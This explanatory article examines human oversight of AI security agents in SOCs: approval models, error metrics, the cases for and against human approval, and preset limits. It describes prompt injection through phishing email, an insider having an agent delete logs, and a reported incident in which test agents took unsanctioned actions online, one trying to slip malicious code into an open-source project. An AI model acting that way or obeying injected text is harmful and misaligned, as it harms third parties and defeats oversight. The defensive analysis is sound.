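# Human oversight of AI agents in security: people, process and technology

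## Security agents and the places a person can stand

Human oversight of AI agents in security covers how people direct, approve, watch and correct software that investigates attacks and can act against them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, for example to query logs or disable an account. The usual users of security agents are the staff of a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them.

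Many SOCs already run such agents. Kelly's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI in which 39% of respondents had AI in full production for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting. In the same survey, 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated, and only 2% of organizations said they fully investigate every alert. Dropzone AI sells these agents, so it has an interest in those numbers. The backlog itself is not in much doubt, though, because Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, found that academic and practitioner evidence agree on the burden.

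### One alert, from detection to containment

Suppose an attacker tries a few common passwords against every account in a company, a technique called password spraying, and gets into one.

In the first stage, detection, monitoring software compares logins, network traffic and activity on each computer with rules and statistical models, and raises an alert when something matches. Engineers write the rules to miss as few threats as possible, so the rules also flag a lot of harmless activity.

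Alert triage, which comes next, means deciding which alerts are real threats and which can be closed. In a traditional SOC, the most junior analysts ("Tier 1") do this, Tier 2 investigates incidents, and Tier 3 hunts for hidden threats and does forensics. Microsoft now sells a triage agent that handles several kinds of alert, including, in a preview version, alerts about accounts compromised by password spraying. The agent starts automatically when an alert appears. It closes the alert if it classifies it as a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the alert as malicious. It records its reasons in both cases, and an analyst can change the verdict.

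Investigation establishes what happened and how far it went. For the sprayed account, this means finding where the login came from, what the intruder opened, and which other accounts the same address tried. The agent described in Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* follows an investigation plan, runs and refines searches, and produces a verdict with an explanation. According to TechInformed, Google says the agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts and cuts a typical 30-minute manual analysis to 60 seconds. These figures don't measure how often the verdicts are right. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* describes how the verdict and a confidence score can feed directly into a playbook, a scripted sequence of response steps, and determine what happens next. Whether anyone reads the verdict before those steps run depends on how the SOC built the playbook.

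The last step is containment, an action that limits an attack, such as isolating a computer or locking an account. Vendors differ on how much of it they leave to people. Google says its product keeps analysts in control of "critical, high-impact actions". Microsoft's automatic attack disruption acts without waiting for analysts. It uses a set of specialized models, rather than one agent reasoning through a case, to combine signals from email, logins and devices into a single incident, identify the accounts and machines the attacker controls, and disable or isolate them. Staff can undo all of these actions afterwards. The agent in SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) also contains account takeovers by itself when its confidence is high.

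### Who decides, and who approves

With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Under full automation, it acts with nobody watching, and people learn of the action later, if at all.

These labels describe actions more than products. As of 2024, the settings described in Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* let a SOC require prior approval for cleaning up every file, only files in operating-system folders, or none. Microsoft called the last setting "full automation" and recommended it, though staff could still review and reverse each action. If someone reviews the actions as they happen, there is a human on the loop, and the name "full automation" is accurate only if nobody does.

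Outside product settings, the terms are much looser. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition of human in the loop as human input in the decision process "at some level", and calls it so vague as to be practically meaningless. Two more careful definitions contradict each other about who decides. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a human in the loop keeps the primary authority to decide. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reserves the phrase for systems where the AI drives the decision and people supply corrections. It uses "AI-in-the-loop" for systems where the person decides and the AI assists.

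The difference between consulting an AI and approving its decisions matters more than the terms used for it. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, a physician is about to prescribe steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury, and the AI points out the diabetes. The physician weighs that against the patient's pain and makes the choice, and could have treated the patient without the AI. The SOC equivalent is an analyst who reads the logs, forms a view and consults an agent along the way. Another analyst might instead receive an approval prompt, which is a request from an agent for permission to take one specific action. The agent has already chosen the evidence, reached the verdict and picked the remedy, so the analyst can only approve or refuse.

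Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, attach different risks to the two arrangements. If the person decides, they may misread the AI's output or rely on it too much, and if the AI decides, it may take a wrong action. That split is probably too simple for an approval prompt, where the agent can be wrong and the person can approve its action anyway. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) reviews research finding that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can arise even when a person keeps formal authority. So a rule that "the analyst makes the final decision" doesn't ensure that the analyst, rather than the AI, is really making it.

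Engineers have long graded these arrangements on scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An agent that works alone and asks for approval only before risky actions is at the fourth level, approver, which is already close to fully autonomous, although marketing that uses the phrase "human in the loop" usually suggests more human control. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so developers can build a very capable agent that must consult its user before every step.

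### What a person can see from each position

Oversight can happen before an agent acts, during the work, or after it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, list the positions a person might occupy and point out that each one comes with different information, delay and workload. Applied to the sprayed account, they look like this:

| Moment | What the person sees | What can slip past |
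|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The task and its limits | Which accounts and machines the agent will end up touching |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps, in outline | A wrong account name inside one command |
| Approving an action | One exact action and the agent's reason for it | Evidence the agent never collected |
| Watching | Every step as it happens | The one step that matters among hundreds |
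| Checking the result | The verdict, the report, the state of the account | Damage during the work, and explanations the agent dropped |
| Investigating afterwards | The full record, plus what later came to light | Whatever the logs left out |

No row covers everything, and moving a person closer to the agent's actions isn't always an improvement. In Zhu and Cai's examples, a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in a command, while an operator who sees every command may miss the consequential one.

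If an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, Zhu and Cai call the exchange notification, not control. Locking an account is mostly reversible, so an analyst who checks ten minutes later can still change the outcome, and the account's owner has lost only ten minutes. Wiping a laptop is much harder to undo, so the agent needs to ask first. The analyst also needs to be able to reject or change the plan, pause the agent, revoke its credentials and restore a safe state.

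### Counting mistakes

A false positive is a harmless event judged malicious, and a false negative is a malicious event judged harmless. Take an invented agent that triages 1,000 alerts, 20 of them from real attacks:

| | Judged malicious | Judged harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really malicious | 15 | 5 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Really harmless | 15 (false positives) | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

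Precision is the share of "malicious" verdicts that are right, here 15 of 30, or 50%. Recall is the share of malicious items that the agent finds, here 15 of 20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / (0.50 + 0.75) = 0.60, and it stays low if either one is low. Accuracy is nearly useless here because the agent gets 980 verdicts right, or 98%, and a program that called every alert harmless would get the same score while finding no attacks.

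Precision also depends on how rare attacks are. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement in one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. If the invented agent received 100,000 alerts at that rate, ten would be real. With the same error rates as before, it would find seven or eight of them and raise about 1,530 false positives, so its precision would drop from 50% to about 0.5%.

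So a single percentage should come with a statement of what it measures. Microsoft gives a confidence level of 99% or higher for automatic containment and defines confidence as precision. If that holds, at most about one containment in a hundred hits something harmless. The figure does not measure recall, the share of attacks that are contained.

When a triage agent closes the alerts it judges to be false alarms and passes the rest to an analyst, the analyst by default checks the agent's false positives but not its false negatives. The false positives are among the alerts passed on, where a second look can expose them. The false negatives are closed with the real false alarms. In the table, that means five attacks among 970 closed alerts that nobody has a particular reason to reopen. Microsoft's agent tags the incidents it handles, so an analyst can search the closed ones, but someone has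 to decide to look.

### Better than the person, or better than both

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Complementarity means that the two together also do better than the AI alone. Industry analysts who claim that a human plus an AI does more than either alone are claiming complementarity, which is much harder to achieve.

Suppose an analyst alone judges 70 of 100 alerts correctly, an agent alone judges 90 correctly, and the analyst reviewing the agent's verdicts judges 85 correctly. The agent augments the analyst, who gets 15 more alerts right than before, but the pair does not achieve complementarity because it gets 5 fewer right than the agent alone.

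The pair's score is the agent's score, plus the wrong verdicts that the analyst corrects, minus the right verdicts that the analyst spoils by overturning them. If the analyst corrects three of the agent's ten errors and spoils eight of its 90 right verdicts, the pair scores 90 + 3 − 8 = 85. To beat the agent, the analyst has to correct more verdicts than they spoil. This gets harder as the agent improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right verdicts to spoil. A trial that only compares analysts with and without the tool would show a 15-point gain, but it wouldn't show that the pair did worse than the agent alone, because it doesn't measure the agent alone.

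### People, process and technology

This trio only loosely matches the model by the management scholar Harold Leavitt to which popular accounts often trace it. Leavitt's model, for which Mind Tools cites a 1965 chapter on organizational change, has four variables: tasks, people, structure and technology. Process isn't one of them, though tasks and structure come close to it. The model's idea that the parts depend on one another does apply to the trio. *Leavitt's Diamond and the Flatter Library* applies the model to a management information centre that computerized early and reorganized its staff only much later, and gives Leavitt's warning that changing just one or two of the variables causes problems.

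In *People, Process, and Technology*, Bruce Schneier (2013) says he popularized the phrase "people, process and technology" in security from 1999, when he founded the company Counterpane, because security at the time was almost all technology. By 2013 he agreed with a writer who wanted to swing back towards automation, because people and process "work on human timescales, not computer timescales". But he cautioned that making sense of an attack sometimes takes human intelligence, and that as long as it does, automated attacks will sometimes have the advantage.

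In the oversight of agents, "people" means the attention, skill and number of the staff whose job is to catch errors. "Process" means the rules about which decisions wait for a person, who answers, and what happens if nobody does. "Technology" means the limits on what an agent can touch, the records it leaves and the means of reversing what it did. The three are hard to separate in practice. In the approval settings that Microsoft described in 2024, a request that went unanswered for seven days expired and counted as a rejection. Software enforces that deadline, but someone had to decide that an unanswered request should be rejected, and that decision only matters in a SOC without enough people to get through the queue.

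## The case for keeping a person in security decisions

Krista Case and Jon Oltsik, analysts at theCUBE Research, made the industry's usual case for keeping a person in security decisions at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. In an interview on theCUBE (2026), a streaming channel owned by the same parent company, Case said that "the human still needs to be in the loop" and that a human plus AI can do more than either alone. She said the vendors she had met seemed to agree on this and that she did too, with some exceptions. Oltsik predicted that AI products would fail in the coming year, partly because of "AI complacency", in which people who have seen an AI be right a few times let it decide everything.

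SiliconANGLE's *Defenders adapt as attackers accelerate* (2026) paraphrases Oltsik as saying that overseeing agents requires the right mix of people, process and technology. In SiliconANGLE's *Agentic AI security tests enterprise defenses as scale outpaces strategy* (2026), he said he was starting to hear that the problem is manageable for companies that bring strategy, intelligence and "the right balance of people, process and technology", but he doubted that many do. He also said that organizations need to be more sensitive to where the human in the loop comes in. This is more useful than a general call for a human in the loop because it makes the person's position something to decide.

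Neither analyst offered measurements. TheCUBE was a paid media partner of Black Hat, where vendors promote the kind of product under discussion, although SiliconANGLE states that sponsors have no editorial control. The interviews are good evidence of what industry analysts believe, but they do little to show that a person and an AI together outperform either one alone.

Many others hold the same view. In February, Alex Michaels of the analyst firm Gartner (2026) told security leaders to build human-in-the-loop frameworks into AI-supported processes and to prioritize people as much as technology. But hardly any of them want a person to approve every step. In IANS's *Black Hat* (2026), a report on what security leaders said at the conference, OpenAI's agent security lead, Fotis Chantzis, says that a monitoring layer can assess an agent's attempts to gain more access without a person approving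 each one. "Keep a human in the loop" can therefore mean that a person approves every action, approves some actions, or has authority only over the rules. The five main arguments for keeping a human in the loop don't all support the same arrangement.

### What the agent doesn't know about the business

Suppose an agent detects the payroll server copying thousands of records to an unfamiliar address at two in the morning. If it has no information that the company is moving to a new payroll provider that week, it has good reason to isolate the server, which could delay wages if payday is the next day. An analyst who knows about the move would leave the server alone.

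Case and Oltsik both made a version of this argument. Case said that defenders need context about attackers and about their own business operations. Oltsik said that a company first has to work out which processes matter, who decides that, and whether a system needs to run all the time.

But an organization can write down a lot of this. The Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian government's cyber security agency, lists interpreting alerts in the context of an organization's own systems and risks as one way AI may help, in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026). An agent with access to the calendar of planned changes would find the payroll move there, possibly more reliably than a junior analyst on the night shift.

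A person is still needed where nobody has recorded the relevant knowledge or made the relevant choice. For example, an agent cannot look up how much downtime a company will accept to stop a possible theft until someone has decided. In the second day's interview on theCUBE (2026), Oltsik gave that decision to executives and the board, who choose whether to accept, reduce or transfer each risk after the head of security explains it and what it would cost to reduce.

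The argument from context mostly supports human authority over the rules. It also supports requiring human approval for actions on systems whose importance staff know but haven't documented. There should be fewer of these systems as the organization documents more, but someone has to have the knowledge before it can be written down. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, warned in the IANS report that companies replacing all their entry-level staff with AI lose the chance to build a "contextual bench".

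### The damage from a wrong containment

Isolating the wrong server can stop a business from working, and records deleted by mistake may be impossible to recover. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends human approval where mistakes could do serious harm, such as before resetting systems or deleting critical records. In one of its scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it does, and investigators lose evidence they may need. The agencies want a person to review any request to delete logs.

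This argument covers only some actions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent locks 1,000 accounts a year, ten of them wrongly, and each wrong lock wastes half an hour of an employee's time. The mistakes waste five hours a year. If an analyst spent three minutes approving each lock, the approvals would take 50 hours, ten times as long as they could save, not counting any harm real intruders did during the wait. Suppose instead that the agent wipes servers, with the same number of actions and mistakes, and each wrongly wiped server takes 200 hours to rebuild. Catching just one of the ten mistakes would then save more time than the 50 hours spent on approvals.

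Official advice is less clear about which actions need a person's approval. In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate asks for approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", but permits autonomous actions that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. Locking an account fits both descriptions, since it changes the account's state and an analyst can undo it. This probably means that an agent may lock accounts by itself once a person has approved that type of action in advance. The joint guidance is stricter and advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out much containment work even if a person approved it.

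The clearest reason to require a person's approval for some of an agent's actions is the damage they could do, but this gives little support for requiring approval for the rest. Reversibility alone doesn't determine which actions need approval. If an agent locks the account that runs a payment system, an analyst can unlock it in seconds and still have a morning's failed payments to deal with.

### Who answers for the decision

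If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's booking system by mistake, someone has to explain the error to the board and reassure the regulator. *Trust and judgement*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a field chief technology officer at the security software vendor Splunk, points out that the organization has to do this, not the AI. The job usually falls to the chief information security officer.

A person can answer for an agent's actions without approving each one. Security chiefs already answer for antivirus software that quarantines files by itself, and for analysts whose individual decisions they never see. They can do this because they choose the rules, can inspect the records, and can change how things work. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency takes a similar position in its standard for government agents. It accepts a human on the loop if the agent keeps reasoning logs that people can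 audit, and it also asks for a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

Requiring a person to approve every action could even make accountability worse. If an analyst approves 200 requests in a shift and one approval is a mistake, the analyst is recorded as having made the decision, but whoever set the agent's permissions and the length of the queue had more control over the outcome. The six agencies say that system designers or operators, and never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Those designers or operators should be accountable for an approval step that nobody could have performed properly.

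Accountability is therefore a reason to give people authority over the rules and to keep good records. The records matter more when several agents share a task. In another of the agencies' scenarios, several agents each handle part of the decision to approve a payment, and the logs are so fragmented that nobody can tell which part caused an error. Having a person sign off on the last step wouldn't make the error easier to trace.

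### Attackers who write to the agent

An agent investigating an attack reads material that the attacker wrote, such as emails, file names and web requests. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in that material for the AI to follow. The joint guidance gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Attackers also change their methods when they learn what a defence detects. If a person checks the agent's work, the attacker has to fool that person as well as the agent, and text written to manipulate an AI may look absurd to a person.

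A person can independently check an agent's decision only if they see something other than the agent's account of events. If an attacker has deceived the agent, an analyst who reads only its summary gets the same false account, confidently worded. The analyst needs the original email or a record that the attacker couldn't edit.

Approval prompts also miss attacks that persuade the agent to do nothing. An analyst can refuse approval if an attacker tricks the agent into trying to lock out the company's administrators. But if the attacker convinces the agent that an intrusion is harmless, the agent closes the alert without prompting anyone, which adds another false negative.

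The threat of manipulation is a reason to require human approval for high-impact actions by agents that have read untrusted material, and an equally good reason for people to reopen some of the alerts those agents closed.

### Uneven reliability on easy tasks

The last argument is that AI models still fail at tasks that should be easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four variants four times.

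The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences between models also grew on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind across all 16 answers.

The models' errors were concentrated on a few questions that they repeatedly got wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try. If its errors were random, it would answer correctly 16 times in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978^16), but it did so 92.4% of the time. Yet a model that failed one question usually answered close variants correctly. If security agents behave the same way, running an agent twice on the same alert may just repeat the mistake, and a good record on similar alerts doesn't guarantee that it will get the next one right. Oltsik's complacent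 user overlooks this when reasoning that the AI was right today and so will be right tomorrow.

The best argument for having a person approve every action, though not a conclusive one, is that people can't know which easy cases to check if they can't predict which ones the agent will get wrong.

But the test differs from work in a SOC. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and gave the models no tools and only one turn. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, while security alerts are mostly text. On text-only questions, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the 16-answer measure. An agent in a long investigation has more chances to make mistakes than a model answering one question, but also more chances to notice and correct them, so it is hard to say whether the figure in a real SOC would be higher or lower.

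People also made mistakes on these questions. They answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had already removed every question that more than one of four people got wrong. People are useful as checkers because they made different mistakes from the models. On the full set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions, at 76%. The models showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling from 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions to 83% on vision.

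A checker with different weaknesses can catch errors that a second run of the same model would repeat. But on text and rule-following, where the models are strong, a person who reviewed everything might well introduce more errors than they fixed. The results therefore favour having a person approve only the kinds of decisions where testing has shown the agent to be weak. The SOC has to do that testing itself, because an agent that asks for help only when it seems unsure would let many of its mistakes through. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%.

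### A case where a person said no

All five arguments depend on the person stopping a bad action, or at least writing rules that would. In July 2026 a person did stop one, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and a human maintainer refused to approve it. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

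Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this figure doesn't estimate how often a security agent would misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left behind.

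The incident shows that a person can refuse an agent that is working hard to win approval. It doesn't show how often people would, because we don't know how many times other reviewers let something similar through. The maintainer was also better placed than many analysts facing an approval prompt, with the ability to examine the proposed code without relying on the agent for evidence, and nothing to lose by refusing. The incident is also an example of requiring approval for only some actions. The maintainer reviewed one change at the point where it would have entered other people's software, and nobody had to approve the many steps that led up to it.

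The people running the agents did less well. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI didn't discover it until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then shut everything down within an hour, but they had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. AISI reported that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

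## The case against relying on human approval

One objection to relying on human approval is that people are too slow and too few for the work, as the three-day delay at AISI suggests. Another is that a person who approves actions without properly checking them makes a system look safer than it is, and then takes the blame when it fails. Hiring more analysts would help with speed and volume, but would do little for those who lack the evidence or authority to refuse an action.

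### What happens in 22 seconds

Much of the argument about speed relies on one figure from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median time between one group of attackers breaking in and a second group having access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Google Cloud (2026) tells public-sector organizations that this makes "traditional, human-speed triage obsolete".

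The 22-second figure measures a hand-off between criminal groups. Some groups specialize in breaking into many organizations cheaply, for instance with fake browser updates, and leave the ransomware to others. They used to sell the access on underground markets. Now they often install the second group's malware during the original infection, which gives that group access almost at once. Mandiant writes that the follow-on attackers work "on their own timeline", so they may not use the access for some time. After 22 seconds, they may have a foothold on only one computer.

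Hand-offs of this kind appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In one case, the second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after a fake browser update, and went on to destroy backups and deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that, across all investigations, intruders were inside for a median of 14 days before detection. So 22 seconds isn't the time a defender has to prevent serious damage. If it were, AI agents would often be too slow as well, since Google's triage agent takes about 60 seconds per investigation.

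A better deadline is the moment when the second group starts working by hand, and Mandiant advises defenders to remove the intruder before then. The 70 minutes comes from a single case, but many SOCs would have missed even that deadline. In *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a survey by Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, investigations finished on average more than two hours after the alert fired.

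An agent that investigates in a minute and then waits for approval keeps most of the time it saved if an analyst answers quickly, but loses all of it if nobody reads the request until morning. The agent would usually be asking to isolate one computer, which an analyst can undo in minutes. The objection that approval takes too long is convincing here, because the company could lose its servers during the wait, while approval could at best spare one employee an interruption.

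### More alerts than analysts

Estimates of the share of alerts that nobody investigates range from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports an average of 28% from a Prophet Security survey, whose respondents blamed a lack of time or staff. Kohgadai's *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (2025) gives the company's figure from a year earlier as 40%. In a Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners, enterprises received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and left 63% uninvestigated, according to Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026). Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* also reports 63%, from a survey by Vectra AI.

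Prophet, Crogl and Vectra all sell AI for this work, and they asked different people different questions in their surveys, so the exact share is unknown. But Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a paper for the security training organization SANS, also puts it at nearly half in many organizations.

In Prophet's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to be material, meaning that it put customer data or the running of the business at risk. For 34%, this happened at least three times in twelve months. Without an agent's unchecked verdict, an alert would often get no verdict at all, which is a good reason not to make every verdict wait for a person.

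How far this counts against approval depends on what needs approving. If an agent triaged Crogl's 4,330 alerts a day and an analyst spent three minutes checking each verdict, the checks would take about 216 hours a day, or 27 analysts on eight-hour shifts. If the agent needed approval only before containment actions, and 3% of alerts led to one, analysts would have about 130 requests a day, or six and a half hours of work. A SOC could manage that, although it would need someone available around the clock. It would get harder as the company added agents, because the same number of analysts would have more requests to review.

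### The queue behind Project Glasswing

Public records of software flaws show what happens when a machine's output has to pass through people. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, security researchers use the company's most advanced models to find flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws in open-source software to the people who maintain it, and lists them in a public ledger. As of 2 November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), which draws on an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck.

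That is a fix rate of about 4%, but the count is probably too harsh. Anthropic (2026) says that 629 of the 5,087 flaws it has reported, or about 12%, now have patches. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) says this larger number includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, and notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Many of the reports are also new. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries in the two months after early September. Even so, only 15 more flaws were marked "fixed" in that time. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

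A longer queue forms before reports reach a maintainer. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November, and the outside security firms that check them had reviewed 6,376, or 17%. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step".

Anthropic has begun to skip the outside check for some findings. It has sent 3,225 directly to maintainers, and in October it launched a scanner whose results maintainers check for themselves. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports of unchecked findings, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. The outside firms, by contrast, confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. One project can't show how reliable unchecked findings are in general, but in this case curl's maintainers had to do the checking themselves.

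Having AI write the fixes wouldn't necessarily clear the queue either. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious flaws under varying conditions. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the software behaved. Both now have successors that may do better. The Glasswing record is good evidence that human review limits how much gets done, but removing that review only helps if the AI's work is reliable enough without it.

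### An approver who only looks like a safeguard

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms, and argued that people are unable to do the job these policies give them. He also argued that the policies do harm by giving false assurance, because the promise of a human check lets agencies adopt faulty tools without dealing with the faults, and lets both agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

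A hypothetical example shows how this could happen in a SOC. A company will let an agent disable accounts only if at most 1 in 100 of its actions is wrong. The agent gets 5 in 100 wrong, so the company adds an approval step and deploys the agent. If analysts catch one error in five, 4 in 100 actions are still wrong. That is four times the rate the company meant to accept, and it would not have deployed the agent without the approval step. Approval can therefore do harm even when approvers catch some errors, if buyers expected them to catch more.

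*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. The person protects the system by absorbing blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators believed a relief valve was shut when it had stuck open. The light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but much of the blame still fell on the operators. An analyst who approves an agent's action is in a similar position if the agent's summary left out the fact that would have changed the decision.

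Green's and Elish's arguments together suggest that if an approval step helps to sell a product, and the analyst is held responsible for the product's errors, neither the vendor nor the managers who bought it have much reason to find out how well the approval works.

Several security writers made similar points about AI agents in 2026. Jason Bloomberg, whose firm advises business leaders and technology vendors, lists a dozen problems with keeping a human in the loop in SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), including the rubber stamp, where the approver has no real power to fix anything, and "accountability laundering", where everyone involved can plausibly deny responsibility. This is nearly the opposite of Elish's worry, because nobody is blamed. Which one happens probably depends on whether the logs name the person who approved the action.

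Steve Tidwell, a director of threat management in the aerospace and defence industry, argues in Security Management's *The Authority Gap* (2026) that a human reviewer of a fast-moving agent weakens the system by adding delay and a false sense of security. Dev Rishi, general manager of AI at the security company Rubrik, compared hitting "approve, approve, approve" to "security theater" in an interview featured in SiliconANGLE's *Three insights you may have missed from theCUBE’s coverage of Black Hat* (2026).

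None of the three includes measurements, and Tidwell's example favours his argument. His reviewer has to spot a deviation of 0.05 millimetres in a 10,000-line log, which hardly anyone could do reliably. Deciding whether to lock one account is much easier. The objection is strong where approvers see too little or far too much, or can't refuse, but weak where they are as well placed as the open-source maintainer in the AISI incident. Only experiments can show how often ordinary approvers do as well as that maintainer did.

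### What the critics would do instead

Most of these critics want people to set limits before the agent starts work. Within those limits, the agent acts by itself, software checks what it does, and people review the results and adjust the limits. In a SOC, the limits might let an agent isolate any laptop but no server, and lock at most 20 accounts an hour. If an attacker tricked the agent into trying to lock out the whole company, it could lock only 20 accounts in the first hour, and staff would have time to notice.

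Markus Nispel of the networking company Extreme Networks compares two hypothetical agents in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*. Both fix a network fault overnight without waking anybody. One stays within set limits and keeps a full record of its changes and reasons. The other makes three additional changes, broader than anyone intended, and nobody hears about them because its constraints didn't require it to flag them. Nobody approved either agent's changes, so the difference comes from the limits and the records. Nispel wants agents to have narrow, temporary permissions that staff can revoke.

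Tidwell would make an agent's authority depend on what it is doing and why, and have software withdraw that authority when the agent's behaviour drifts. He would also plant decoy files that no legitimate task requires, so an agent that opens one sets off a silent alarm. Rubrik sells a product that controls an agent's access one tool call at a time.

Bloomberg is more sceptical of machine review, and writes that using AI to control agents is difficult and expensive, and works only part of the time. He considers preset limits useful but insufficient, because businesses will keep pressing to loosen them. He argues that agents should assist people and never make decisions that directly affect the business. Taken literally, that would stop an agent from locking a payroll clerk's account at night, and the SOC would again have to wait for an analyst. Bloomberg and Rishi both reject human in the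 loop as vendors usually sell it, but Bloomberg wants people to make more of the decisions, while Rishi wants to reduce the number of approvals they give.

Companies on both sides of this debate have products to sell. Rishi's company sells an alternative to the approvals he criticizes. ISG Research (2026) saw several kinds of vendor at Black Hat competing to supply the "control plane" for autonomous security, the layer from which a company would govern its agents. Vendors make money from approval too, and Bloomberg complains that those selling agent governance offer a human in the loop as their automatic answer. Tidwell writes as a practitioner, and his article promotes no product.

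### Judgment at an earlier stage

Preset limits still depend on human judgment, because someone has to choose them. A security chief who lets an agent isolate any laptop has in effect approved thousands of future isolations in one decision. This approach has strong advantages, because the chief can spend a week on the question, can ask other departments what they can't do without, and is senior enough to answer for the result.

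The drawback of setting rules in advance is that the chief decides without seeing the particular case. If a hospital's inventory lists the computer that controls a medicine cabinet as an ordinary laptop, an agent could isolate it without breaking any rule, while an analyst asked to approve the action might have recognized the machine's name. A mistaken rule also does damage every time it applies until somebody notices, whereas a mistaken approval affects only one action.

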